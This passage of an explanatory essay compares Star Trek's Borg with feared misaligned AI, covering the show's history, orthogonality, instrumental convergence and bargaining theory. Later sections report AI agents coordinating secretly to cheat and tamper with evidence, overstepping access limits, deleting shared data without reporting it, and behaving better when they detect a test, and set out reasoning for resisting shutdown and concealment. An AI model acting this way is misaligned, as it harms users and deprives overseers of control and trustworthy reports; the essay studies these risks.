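# The Borg as a model of hostile machine intelligence, and how fiction shapes fears of AI

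## The Borg on screen and the terms used in AI risk

The Borg are a fictional people in the American science fiction franchise *Star Trek*. They are cyborgs, part living body and part machine, whose implants join them in a single group mind called the Collective. They travel the galaxy in enormous cube-shaped ships. When they meet a species whose technology or knowledge they can use, they take both its machines and its people, a process they call assimilation. A captured person receives implants, loses all will of their own and becomes a "drone" that works for the Collective. Before taking a ship or a planet, the Borg announce that resistance is futile, and people who have never watched an episode now use the phrase about anything that looks too big to stop. In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), the Borg have become a common picture of a mind that nobody can reason with.

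### From insects to cyborgs

The Borg first appeared in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which follows the crew of the starship Enterprise. The ship belongs to Starfleet, which explores space and defends a union of planets called the Federation. The series lacked a convincing enemy in its first season. The writers had created a species called the Ferengi for the part, but the Ferengi came across as comical. Maurice Hurley, a writer and co-executive producer on the show, proposed a race of insects with one shared mind.

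Hurley explained the attraction in the March 1990 issue of the magazine *Starlog*, in an interview that the *Star Trek* encyclopedia Memory Alpha reproduces in part. He said that an insect mentality is relentless, and that such creatures feel nothing toward you and do not mind if they all die on the way to their goal: "They have their own imperative, their own agenda and that's it."

The show could not afford insects, so Hurley kept the shared mind but put it in human-shaped bodies. He took the name "Borg" from the word "cyborg". The make-up department covered the actors' heads in foam, tubes and parts from broken electronic equipment, and glued the actors into their suits. The first Borg episode still ran $50,000 over budget.

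Michael Westmore, who ran that department, gave the drones the pallor of a zombie so that viewers would recognise "a creature that couldn't be reasoned or negotiated with" (quoted on Memory Alpha). The costume designer, Durinda Rice Wood, worked from a different idea: drones live for centuries and replace worn-out body parts with mechanical ones, which is why one has an eyepiece and another a false arm. On that account the implants are repairs, and they don't imply that the drones were kidnapped.

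Hurley had planned to introduce the new enemy gradually over three linked episodes, but a writers' strike in 1988 ended the plan. Only one part of the build-up survived, a mystery in the first-season episode "The Neutral Zone", in which something has scooped whole outposts off their planets.

### The first two stories

"Q Who", the episode in which the Borg finally appear, aired in May 1989 and drew 10.3 million viewers, more than any later episode of that season. Q is a nearly all-powerful being who likes to torment the Enterprise's captain, Jean-Luc Picard. Q decides that Picard is too sure of himself and throws the ship seven thousand light years into unexplored space. There the crew find a planet with all its industry torn out, and then a cube-shaped ship that does not answer their signals. A drone appears in the engine room and starts examining the equipment. Picard tells it that the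 crew mean no harm. "You're nothing to him," Q says. The ship's security chief kills the drone, and a second one arrives at once, immune to the weapon that killed the first. It finishes the survey, removes some components from the corpse and leaves.

In their only message to the Enterprise in the episode, the Borg say that they have analysed its defences and found them inadequate, and that they will punish any attempt to use them. Then they cut a slice out of the hull with eighteen people inside. The Enterprise damages the cube, but the cube repairs itself and gives chase, and no weapon works a second time. Picard finally begs Q to take the ship home, and Q does. The critic behind Jammer's Reviews explains that the episode is frightening because reasoning or better technology solves almost every problem in the series, but neither works here.

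The second story, "The Best of Both Worlds", aired in two parts, in June and September 1990. It was the franchise's first cliffhanger, according to the Television Academy's *How Star Trek's First Cliffhanger Made TV History* (2025). This time the Borg come to Federation space. They ask for Picard by name, abduct him and turn him into Locutus, a spokesman with Picard's face and all his knowledge. Nobody on the show had said the famous line "resistance is futile" before this story, as Siegler points out in *The Best of Both Worlds Part I*.

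Keith DeCandido (2012) retells the second part in *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch*. The crew have turned the ship's deflector dish into a weapon. Picard knew about it, so the Collective knows too, and the shot does nothing. Starfleet gathers forty ships near the star Wolf 359, and one cube destroys all but one of them. William Riker, Picard's second in command, hails the cube and asks to discuss terms. Locutus answers that discussion is irrelevant because there are no terms, and he sees that Riker is only playing for time.

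Riker's crew save Earth by taking Locutus back from the cube and using his link to the Collective. Data, the ship's android officer, connects through him and finds that the commands for power and defence are well protected. Picard briefly regains control and says "sleep", and Data realises that the command for the drones' rest-and-repair cycle has weaker protection. Data sends it, the attack stops, and the cube blows up a few minutes later. DeCandido finds this implausible, since in "Q Who" the Borg came out of the same cycle stronger than before. The script's history may explain the ending. Michael Piller wrote the first part without knowing how the second would end, so he still had to find a way to defeat an enemy that forty ships could not damage.

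### What people borrow from the Borg

Five traits from these stories recur when people compare the Borg with AI.

- The Borg have one mind. The Enterprise's counsellor, who can sense other minds, finds a single one spread across the whole cube, with no leader anywhere in it. Borg ships have no bridge, and when the Collective meets a problem, every drone works on it.
- They adapt to every weapon. An attack succeeds once or a few times, and then their shields adjust and it is useless. Because the drones share their thoughts, what kills one of them protects the rest.
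- They have no interest in talk. Drones ignore anyone who is neither a threat nor worth taking, even intruders who are walking around their ship. Shawn Taylor, who teaches at San Francisco State and took part in a round table on Eric Molinsky's podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, calls them "malignant and not malicious", like a cancer.
- They absorb whomever they defeat. A captured officer brings along tactics and passwords, so that each loss strengthens the other side. Kevin Decker, another guest of Molinsky's, thinks one of the worst moments in any Borg story is meeting a former crewmate who now fights for them.
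- They announce that resistance is futile. A few isolated people they simply take, without comment, but a ship or a whole civilisation hears the speech first.

The Borg's goals are less consistent than this list may suggest. In "Q Who", Q tells the crew that the Borg care only about the ship's technology, which they have identified as something they can consume, and the eighteen dead seem to have been in the way. By 1990 the Borg want people. The script of "The Best of Both Worlds" mentions this change in a line of dialogue, but later episodes treat the Borg as if they had always wanted people. The explanation for Borg babies also changed. In "Q Who", Riker finds a nursery on the cube and supposes that the Borg are born in the ordinary way and get their first implants straight after birth. Later writers decided that the Borg do not reproduce at all, which turned the infants into captives.

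### The Queen

The 1996 film *Star Trek: First Contact* made the largest revision to the Borg by giving the Collective a Queen, who has a face and a temper and calls herself "I". Ron Moore, one of the film's writers, acknowledges in SlashFilm's *Creating Star Trek's Borg Queen Was A Unique Challenge Behind The Scenes* that the idea was "antithetical to the idea of the Borg", who were frightening because there were no individuals among them. But a collective voice gives actors nobody to play to in a scene, so after much debate the writers decided to give the heroes someone to deal with.

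In SlashFilm's *Star Trek's Writers Didn't Invent The Borg Queen*, Brannon Braga, who wrote the film with Moore, recalls a complaint from higher up that the Borg were boring, just zombies, and needed a voice. He thinks, but isn't certain, that it came from Jonathan Dolgen, who ran the Paramount studio. The two accounts are compatible and give the same reason, that it is hard to write a two-hour film about an enemy that will not talk.

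Fans still disagree about what the Queen is. In *Everything You Need to Know About the Borg Queen*, a guide on the official *Star Trek* site, Dinh compares her to the queen of an insect colony who gives the hive its order and direction. This returns to Hurley's insects but adds the ruler that "Q Who" had left out. Christina Valeo, also on Molinsky's panel, calls her almost an "anti Borg". She is easier to beat because she has feelings that Data can play on, and in the film he deceives her at the decisive moment. In later series, the Borg even strike bargains. Anyone who uses the Borg as a picture of a leaderless mind that ignores every offer is therefore describing the Borg of 1989 and 1990.

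### Superintelligence, misaligned AI and group minds

The Borg are captured people whom the Collective has turned into cyborgs and whose minds it has joined together, not an artificial intelligence. Machine intelligence does play some part, since Riker is astonished in "Q Who" to find that the Borg can link AI directly into a humanoid brain. But the episodes leave the Borg's origin unclear, and none of the early ones traces it to a computer that escaped its makers. In 2019 some viewers of a newer series, *Star Trek: Discovery*, guessed that its villain, a rogue AI called Control, would turn out to be the ancestor of the Borg. Michelle Paradise, one of the producers, replied that the writers had not been thinking of the Borg. It is still easy to mistake the Borg for an AI, as SlashFilm does when its article about Braga's recollections describes them before the Queen as "an unreasonable machine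 intelligence".

The debate about AI risk has its own vocabulary, and three of its terms are easily confused with what appears on screen.

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion, but it can only play chess. A single superintelligence would have that kind of lead in engineering, law, military planning and persuasion. The term describes a system's ability and doesn't specify its goals or whether it has feelings. A superintelligence could also exist without a body.

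A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. For example, the owners of a video site may want contented viewers. Contentment is hard to measure, so the engineers train the recommendation program to maximise minutes watched, and it learns to recommend videos that keep people up late into the night. The program has no ill will towards viewers, but it has learned a goal slightly different from the one the owners intended. Misalignment comes in degrees and is separate from ability. A weak system can be badly misaligned and do little harm, while a superintelligence might do exactly what its makers hoped. Researchers who fear a catastrophe are worried about a highly capable system pursuing a goal that nobody chose.

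A group mind is a set of bodies or minds that think and act as one. The everyday example is a beehive, which finds food and defends its nest as if it had a single plan. The comparison is imperfect because bees don't share thoughts, whereas the members of a group mind in science fiction can. H. G. Wells described an alien hive society in 1901, and the first known use of "group mind" in the genre is in Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930). A group mind whose members keep no will of their own, like the Collective, is usually called a "hive mind". In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), by contrast, a handful of dog-like animals form one person by exchanging thoughts through sound, and each animal affects the character of the whole. Group minds and AI are separate concepts, and either can exist without the other.

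### A fiction as a model

Using a fiction as a model means applying some of its features to a real case and leaving out the others. A familiar example from computer security is the "Trojan horse", a program that someone installs willingly and that hides something harmful. The comparison uses the welcome gift and the hidden danger from the Greek legend, but not the wood, the soldiers or the ten-year siege. It doesn't mislead people because they agree on which features apply.

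There is no such agreement about the Borg. In Reactor's *Resistance is futile* (2025), the historian Surekha Davies compares them with large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. The Borg seize the knowledge and talents of individuals by force and say it serves a greater good, and Davies sees the same thing in the way the AI industry treats other people's creative work. Someone who worries about superintelligence would focus on other features, chiefly the Borg's indifference and speed of adaptation, and could leave the theft out. Critics have also used the Borg as a picture of communism and of capitalism. Because the Borg have been used to represent so many things, a comparison with them probably shows little unless the writer says which features are supposed to match.

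The features of the Borg that nobody picked also deserve some suspicion. The Borg announce themselves before they attack, and they fight in the open, in one large ship. They look invincible until the last ten minutes, when a single word stops them. A person whose idea of dangerous AI comes from these episodes might expect a warning, a hidden off switch, or no hope at all, and each expectation would come from what a television script needed in 1990.

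People who bring up the Borg in arguments about AI tend to make two claims at once. The first is that an advanced AI would be like the Borg in the ways that matter, so nobody could reason with it or stop it for long. The second is that stories like the Borg's shape what the public fears. Either could be true without the other. The first depends on how an AI with unintended goals would behave and what it would gain by dealing with humans. Testing the second requires surveys of viewers and experiments on them.

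## How closely the Borg resemble the AI that safety researchers fear

The misaligned superintelligence that safety researchers fear is still hypothetical, so comparing it with the Borg means comparing two imagined things. But the case for worrying about the AI rests on premises that a reader can dispute one at a time, even if some critics call it a story too. The Borg and the AI match fairly well on one of the five features in the table, partly on another and badly on the other three.

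| Feature | The Borg of 1989 and 1990 | A misaligned superintelligence | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Take useful technology, later people too; ignore everyone else | Pursues whatever goal its training produced; bears people no ill will | Fairly close |
| Origin | Arrive from deep space, already powerful | Companies build it, test it and sell it | None |
| Unity | One mind across all the drones | Could be a single system or thousands of copies | Partial |
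| Visibility | Announce themselves and attack in the open | Has reason to look harmless while people can still stop it | Opposite |
| Use for people | Turn captives into drones | Needs human help at first, perhaps none later | Weak |

### Malice, indifference and incompatible aims

Malice means wanting someone to be harmed for its own sake. An indifferent agent does not care whether others are harmed, like a builder who pours concrete over an anthill. Two agents have incompatible aims when they cannot both get what they want, whatever they feel about each other. A couple bidding against a stranger for a house may wish the stranger well, but only one side can buy it. Indifference is dangerous only when aims also conflict, because a machine that did not care about people would still leave them alone if it wanted nothing they need.

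In *The Terminator* (1984), the film most people think of when they imagine hostile AI, the AI acts with something close to malice. A military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and then builds machines to hunt down and kill the survivors. A sequel adds that Skynet attacked because its operators had tried to switch it off, a motive that safety researchers take much more seriously than hatred.

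The Borg don't hunt people out of hatred. The first drone aboard the Enterprise ignores the crew. Locutus later seems puzzled that people fight back, and tells the Enterprise that the Borg only wish to raise the quality of life for all species. By then the Borg want people for what they can add to the Collective, so they are no longer indifferent to them, as a builder is to ants, but they still bear no grudge against those who resist. They are terrifying even without malice because their aims are incompatible with anyone's freedom.

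The Borg are closer than Skynet to the AI that safety researchers describe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the danger, wrote in 2008 that such an AI would neither love nor hate people, but could use their atoms for something else.

### Can a brilliant machine have a stupid goal?

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine clever enough to defeat humanity could therefore still want something pointless, though many people's first reaction is that it would be too clever for that. Bostrom named this idea the orthogonality thesis, a term from geometry, where a move along one axis of a graph leaves the position on the other axis unchanged.

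Intelligence in this argument means skill at working out which actions lead to which results. Correct predictions, however many, don't determine which results are worth wanting. A chess program normally plays to win, but a programmer could reverse its scoring so that it plays to lose. It would still need great skill to force a competent opponent to checkmate it.

Bostrom's best-known example, which he has used since 2003, is the paperclip maximiser, in which a manufacturer gives a superintelligence the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It improves the factory, acquires others, and eventually turns all the material it can reach into paperclips or machines for making them. It may understand that the manufacturer never wanted this, but that wouldn't stop it, because its goal is to make paperclips, not to do what the manufacturer wants.

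Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), object that the argument relies on two meanings of intelligence. The machine needs general intelligence to outwit every human, and in humans that includes the ability to question whether a goal makes sense. But it has to lack that ability, and have only the narrower skill of choosing means to an end, to go on making paperclips forever. Defenders of the thesis reply that the machine could question its goal but would have to judge it by its existing standards, which favour more paperclips. The disagreement depends on an old question in moral philosophy, whether recognising that something is good can motivate a mind that didn't care about it before.

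Even if the defenders are right, the thesis only concerns which combinations are possible, not how likely they are. Developers train models on human writing and then reward the behaviour they like, rather than picking goals at random from all the possible ones. This training may make anything like the paperclip goal very unlikely, or it may produce different faults.

There is a little evidence on whether more capable AI models behave better. The UK's AI Security Institute found models cheating in every one of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). CyberScoop reports that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and the researchers suspect that developers' training methods are responsible. The orthogonality thesis would lead one to expect no link between capability and cheating, but cheating on a test is very different from having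 a final goal, and the models differ from one another much less than any of them would from a superintelligence.

### Why different goals lead to the same steps

Most strange goals sound harmless, so the orthogonality thesis would alarm few people without a second idea, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Bostrom later named instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals have reasons to take the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to cure malaria both do better with more money and computers, and neither can pursue its goal once someone has turned it off.

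A little arithmetic makes the reasoning explicit. Let V be the value that finishing the job has by the machine's own goal. Let p be the chance that the job gets done if the machine keeps running, and q the chance that it gets done if someone switches the machine off. Let c be the cost of resisting, including the risk of getting caught. The machine then has a reason to resist whenever

(p − q) × V > c

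Suppose a machine's chance of finishing its job is 0.9 if it stays on (p) and 0.1 if it is switched off (q), and success is worth 100 (V). Staying on then adds 80 in expected value, so it is worth any loss smaller than that. The formula has no term for fear of death or dislike of the operator, and it works for any job. It also works for resources, if p is the chance of success with an extra computer and q is the chance without it.

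The same formula shows when the pressure disappears. Good security raises c, and a modest goal keeps V small. If another machine will finish the job anyway, q is about as high as p, and the machine gains nothing by saving itself. Developers could also try to give the machine a goal that includes accepting shutdown, so that resisting would defeat that goal.

J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that the convergence is weaker than Bostrom thought. Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. Such an agent leans towards keeping its desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later. Gallow found no general lean towards self-preservation or acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to a prediction of catastrophe. This is a serious objection to any claim about all possible goals,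 but it has less force for the agents that companies actually build, because customers pay for agents that finish long and difficult jobs, and for those jobs p is usually well above q.

The Borg take nearly all the convergent steps. They gather technology and knowledge, repair themselves and improve their defences. Even the drones' willingness to die fits, since the Collective carries on without them. But the Borg have no clear final goal for these steps to serve. The Queen in *First Contact* talks of evolving towards perfection, which could mean almost anything. Whether a machine with these incentives would bargain depends on what it could get by taking instead.

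### Where the likeness fails

The Borg come from outside the Federation, and nobody in the early episodes could have made them differently. In *How to Succeed at Becoming Borg (Without Really Trying)*, Sanchez (2006) pointed out that no *Star Trek* series or film had yet explained their origin. Sanchez saw a chicken-and-egg problem in any explanation, because a hive mind can't have a first member.

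AI is built by people who have customers. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk depends heavily on the people who build the systems and the societies that govern them. He points to careful training, inspection of what a model is doing internally, and willingness to hold a model back. Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, is skeptical of Amodei but agrees on this point. He writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that new technologies develop in whatever direction is most profitable, and that regulation can change which direction that is.

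Because companies build AI models, they have options that Picard does not have with the Borg. A company can test a model before release, change its training or withdraw it, though it may decide not to because a rival would get ahead. The Borg cut through a ship's hull to get in, but a misaligned AI would not need to break in, because its customers would already have given it access to their email, their software and perhaps their bank accounts.

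The Borg's habit of announcing themselves is an equally poor guide to how a hostile AI would behave. A warning gives the other side time to prepare, which raises c in the formula above. An AI that expected people to switch it off if they knew its plans would have a reason to behave well until they could no longer switch it off.

The Borg also take captives, because the Collective needs bodies and wants people inside it. A misaligned AI would at first need people to run power stations and chip factories, and perhaps to sign contracts for it. Once machines could do that work, it might have no use for people. It would not need recruits either, since software can copy itself. Surekha Davies likened the AI industry to the Borg because it absorbs what people write, but the writers themselves remain outside it, some as customers.

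### The fear of joining, and two people who don't share it

The Borg represent a fear of collective thinking, which has little to do with the fear of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Venkatesh Rao, in *Graph Minds*, calls it "Fear of the Borg" and finds it odd, because people happily lose themselves in a crowd when they dance, pray or fight together but recoil from the idea of thinking together. Rao cannot name a mainstream story that shows advanced collective thinking in a good light. In *The Matrix*, for example, the free humans celebrate at a rave, while the shared simulation is a prison.

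Rao also notices that people find merging with one another more threatening than enslavement by an alien intelligence. Enslavement is "merely oppression", whereas merging is assimilation. Nobody writes the story in which humans link their brains to defeat an AI bent on making paperclips, which Rao jokingly pictures as "Borg cube vs. AGI paperclip factory" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). The joke helps distinguish the two monsters. The paperclip maximiser has no interest in anyone's individuality and would destroy people as a side effect of its work, whereas the Borg would keep a captive's body and knowledge but erase the person.

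Rao thinks the fear is harmful because markets, bureaucracies and companies already think collectively, and a culture that treats them only as villains won't learn to build better ones. *Graph Minds* is the first in a series of essays and doesn't reach a conclusion, and Rao allows that there may turn out to be "no such thing as a good Borg".

After seeing *First Contact* in 1997, Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on the far future of humanity, told a mailing list that he had cheered for the Borg (*Borg... sounds swedish (Review, Rants, Spoilers and Speculation)*, 1997). His essay *We, Borg* treats group minds as a form of life that people might one day choose. He uses the word "borganism" for beings that have merged their wills into one, and "units" for the members.

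In this account, minds can unite to different degrees, depending on how much information passes between them and how deep into each mind it goes. Speech and gesture carry perhaps 10 to 100 bits a second. The bundle of nerves joining the two halves of a human brain could in theory carry about ten billion bits a second, and the halves normally feel like one person. A group might become a single mind somewhere between those figures, though Sandberg doubts that there is a sharp line. He counts states and organisations as simple group minds with very slow connections.

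On this view, the Borg's most famous habit, assimilating people by force, is also a poor strategy. Unwilling units are likely to be more trouble than their extra brainpower is worth, unless the group can wipe and rebuild their minds. Growing new units inside the group would work better, as would copying one person whose copies get along with each other. The drones' blank faces also have an innocent explanation, because units that share their feelings directly don't need facial expressions to show them.

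Sandberg also lists weaknesses. A bad idea could spread very fast through a closely linked group. The group might suppress dissent and lose touch with reality, or selfish units might live off the others' work. He notes that in nature single cells and solitary animals still outnumber the creatures that have merged, which suggests that group minds needn't outcompete everyone else. His case is strongest for unions that, unlike the Borg, people join freely and can leave.

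### Four kinds of collective

The phrase "hive mind" covers several arrangements that work differently and would fail differently.

- In a group mind like the Collective, thoughts pass directly between members. Goertzel, in *Is a Human Borg-Mind Inevitable?*, regards the Borg's total unity as an exaggeration for the sake of entertainment.
- In a swarm, separate agents coordinate through signals and none of them holds the plan. An ant colony has no overseer, and nothing in a worker's brain amounts to a blueprint of the whole, as the biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson put it in a passage that Matthews (2023), in *Hive and Distributed Mind*, quotes.
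- Copies of one AI model have the same "weights", the numbers that training has set, and so the same habits and blind spots. But each copy works from its own instructions and sees only its own task. Two copies may run side by side without either having any sign of the other.
- An institution joins separate agents through rules, roles and records. A bank can follow a policy that none of its staff likes, and it can outlive all of them.

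The philosopher John Danaher distinguishes how unified a society is in its reasoning from how unified it is in what its members experience. The Borg are highly unified in both. A well-run institution may reason as a unit while its members share no experiences. AI can be compared with the Borg only on reasoning, since nobody knows whether AI systems experience anything.

These distinctions affect which defenses would work. Data's sleep command disables the whole cube because every drone depends on one mind. Copies of an AI model would not pass such a command to one another, but a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest, and a repair to the model improves every copy made from it. The obvious defense against a swarm is to cut its signals.

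The large teams of AI agents that companies now use are mostly copies of a model, organised like an institution. A developer starts many copies, gives each a part of the job, and has another agent or an ordinary program check and combine the results. The copies don't need a shared mind, any more than the staff of an accounting firm do.

### The swarm of July 2026

One group of agents that summer is harder to classify. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of the evaluation group's staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, describes a hack that lasted several days while the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart,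 but roughly 700 of them found a way to communicate and pursued goals that none could have achieved alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

According to Leech and Fraser's *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (2026), tens of thousands of agents ran during the period in July. Of these, 1,196 that had started out independent found the board, and more than 700 used it to discuss cheating. Parts of the test could not be solved honestly, and within four hours the linked agents had a general method of cheating on it. They developed a group identity, a dialect and a ranking by merit, and some sacrificed themselves for the group. They also put a lot of effort into tampering with evidence. The agents communicated in English or something close to it, on OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI repeatedly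 failed to notice or respond over two months.

This looks more like the Borg than anything else on record, but it was not a group mind. The agents exchanged written messages. Most never found the board, and hundreds that did seem not to have joined the talk of cheating, whereas a Borg drone cannot opt out. The agents began as separate runs, became a swarm once they could signal to one another, and then developed some features of an institution, such as rank and a source of authority. Leech and Fraser write that the agents apparently gave the board as much authority as their developers' instructions.

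*We, Borg* anticipates much of this. Sandberg points out that linking every unit to every other is wasteful because the number of links grows with the square of the number of units. Connecting 1,196 agents this way would take 714,610 links, whereas a shared board needs one per agent. He also worries about ideas that spread too fast, which fits how quickly the agents worked out a shared cheat.

The incident persuaded Amodei that AI companies should slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the agents as having acted essentially as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he fears a more capable swarm with the same faults. He wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm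 might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposes putting outside evaluators inside every leading company, setting common limits on the pace of development among democratic countries, and then trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

The warning's account of what happened is better supported than its timetable. Hundreds of agents were observed coordinating against their makers' intentions, and outside investigators examined the episode. The timetable is a forecast that assumes ability will keep growing quickly while the faults stay the same. Karpf agrees that commercial racing makes harm more likely, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

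"Fanatically devoted" may also claim too much. In January, Amodei (2026) had complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* of people who discussed AI risk in language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and this phrase sounds a little like both. An agent that ends its own run to help the others need not be devoted to anything except the result. If the rest of the group is more likely to succeed without it, q is higher than p and the agent has no reason to keep running. Sandberg makes a related point about group minds, that a unit loses little by dying if similar units survive. This makes the behaviour less eerie but no safer, because the members would have little objection if someone tried to stop the group by shutting them down one at a time.

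### What current agents do when a task gets hard

Swarms are rare, and most of the evidence about the goals of present systems comes from single agents doing ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of misbehaviour by Claude. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone's server. It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. It got round restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and it used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that one of the forms was an invented tip to the police.

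Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle when it should have stopped. The company thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the cases, but real users often give vague instructions.

Anthropic had reported more serious cases earlier in the year, in which Claude attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic wrote that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise, though in some cases they tried to abandon it. Each case involved one copy of Claude, which neither sought out other agents nor hid what it had done. Yet when researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation, the model Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still attacked.

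In these cases, the model caused harm by pursuing a goal a human had assigned too hard. There was no malice, and no sign of a plan that outlasted the task. The cases resemble the builder and the anthill on a small scale, because other people's property counted for less than finishing the job. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, since a locked door is an obstacle to almost any task. But a more mundane explanation also fits, which is that training rewarded finishing tasks and too seldom rewarded stopping.

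Anthropic has also studied models that act against a user's instructions on a motivation of their own, for example by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. These cases come closer to what researchers fear than cases of excessive zeal do, because nobody had assigned the goal.

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published figures from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that allow comparison between companies. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the testers ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and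 finished without reporting the deletion.

The Borg are a bad guide to how AI models cheat, because they behave identically everywhere and nobody can train them out of it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The rate can differ enormously even between two models from one company, since a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%. Capable agents clearly don't have to cheat as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash did.

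A low score is harder to interpret. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a warning that such cheating points to larger problems where the stakes are higher, but a low score doesn't show that a model is free of those problems. In November a contributor to the forum LessWrong placed Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that tempts agents to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, some of the improvement in cheating rates may come from models that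 recognise a test and behave better during it. A test score alone can't distinguish that from a real change in what the model is trying to do.

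## Why the Borg refuse to negotiate, and whether an AI would

When Riker offers to discuss terms in "The Best of Both Worlds", Locutus tells him that there are none. The Borg may refuse because they expect to win, just as a chess player who is winning easily turns down a draw, and not because they are too alien to bargain. Whether the Borg or an AI would make a deal depends largely on what they could get without one.

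### Four reasons to refuse every offer

An opponent is non-negotiable when no available agreement is better, by its own standards, than taking what it wants. Its tone is a poor guide to whether this is so. A landlord who shouts that the rent is final may still prefer a lower rent to an empty flat, while a charming bailiff with a court order may have no reason to settle for anything less than the keys. An agreement is available only if somebody can propose it, both sides can carry it out, and each has reason to expect that the other will.

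An opponent can end up in this position in four ways.

- It can take everything. If force brings it the whole prize at no cost, no share of the prize will tempt it.
- Nobody can divide the prize. Two princes who claim the same throne can't each sit on half of it.
- Neither side can trust the other's promises. A deal may suit both sides better than a fight and still fail, because one of them will gain by breaking it later.
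- There is nobody to talk to. Locusts eat the crop, and the farmer has no way of making them an offer.

The remedy depends on which of these is at work. A translator would help the farmer but would be no use against an enemy who can win without losing anything.

### How much the losing side can keep

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders ever fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so they would do better to agree beforehand, without fighting, on whatever the war would settle.

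In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100. If they can't agree, they can fight for the whole sum. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning, so it is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20). Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than a fight. Fearon calls the set of such splits the bargaining range.

The same sums work when one side is much stronger. Suppose that an AI and humanity are in dispute over a prize worth 100, such as control of the world's resources. The AI would win a war with probability 0.9, and fighting would cost it 5 and humans 10. Fighting is then worth

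- to the AI: 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85
- to humans: 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0

Any deal that leaves humans with more than 0 and less than 15 is better than war for both sides. The range is 15 wide because the two sides together would lose that much by fighting (5 + 10), and a deal lets them divide it instead. The model doesn't predict where in the range they would settle. People might still dislike the result, since even the best deal in this range leaves them with less than 15% of a world they now run.

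If the AI is certain to win but would lose 5 by fighting, war is worth 95 to it, and humans can still hope to keep up to 5. If it would lose nothing by fighting, war is worth the full 100, and anything humans keep is a loss to the AI. Fearon's proof that a bargain always exists doesn't cover this case, because it depends on both sides losing something by fighting. That is a safe assumption for states, but it may not hold for a superintelligence that could win quickly and without damaging anything it wanted.

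Humans would then need to offer something that the AI cannot take by force. A robber can empty a shop's till but cannot take next month's sales, which depend on the shopkeeper opening the shop. Suppose humans' willing work would add 20 to the total and that a conquest would destroy it. Peace is then worth 120 in all, so the AI gains from any deal that gives it more than 100, and humans can keep up to 20.

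Fearon also assumes that neither side prefers to gamble. Most leaders would rather have half of a disputed province for certain than toss a coin for all of it. A leader who preferred the coin toss would be acting like a compulsive gambler, and Fearon can think of few such leaders, though Hitler may have been one. An AI could prefer the gamble if its training had taught it to treat anything short of complete success as failure.

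### Thrones, gunslingers and growing powers

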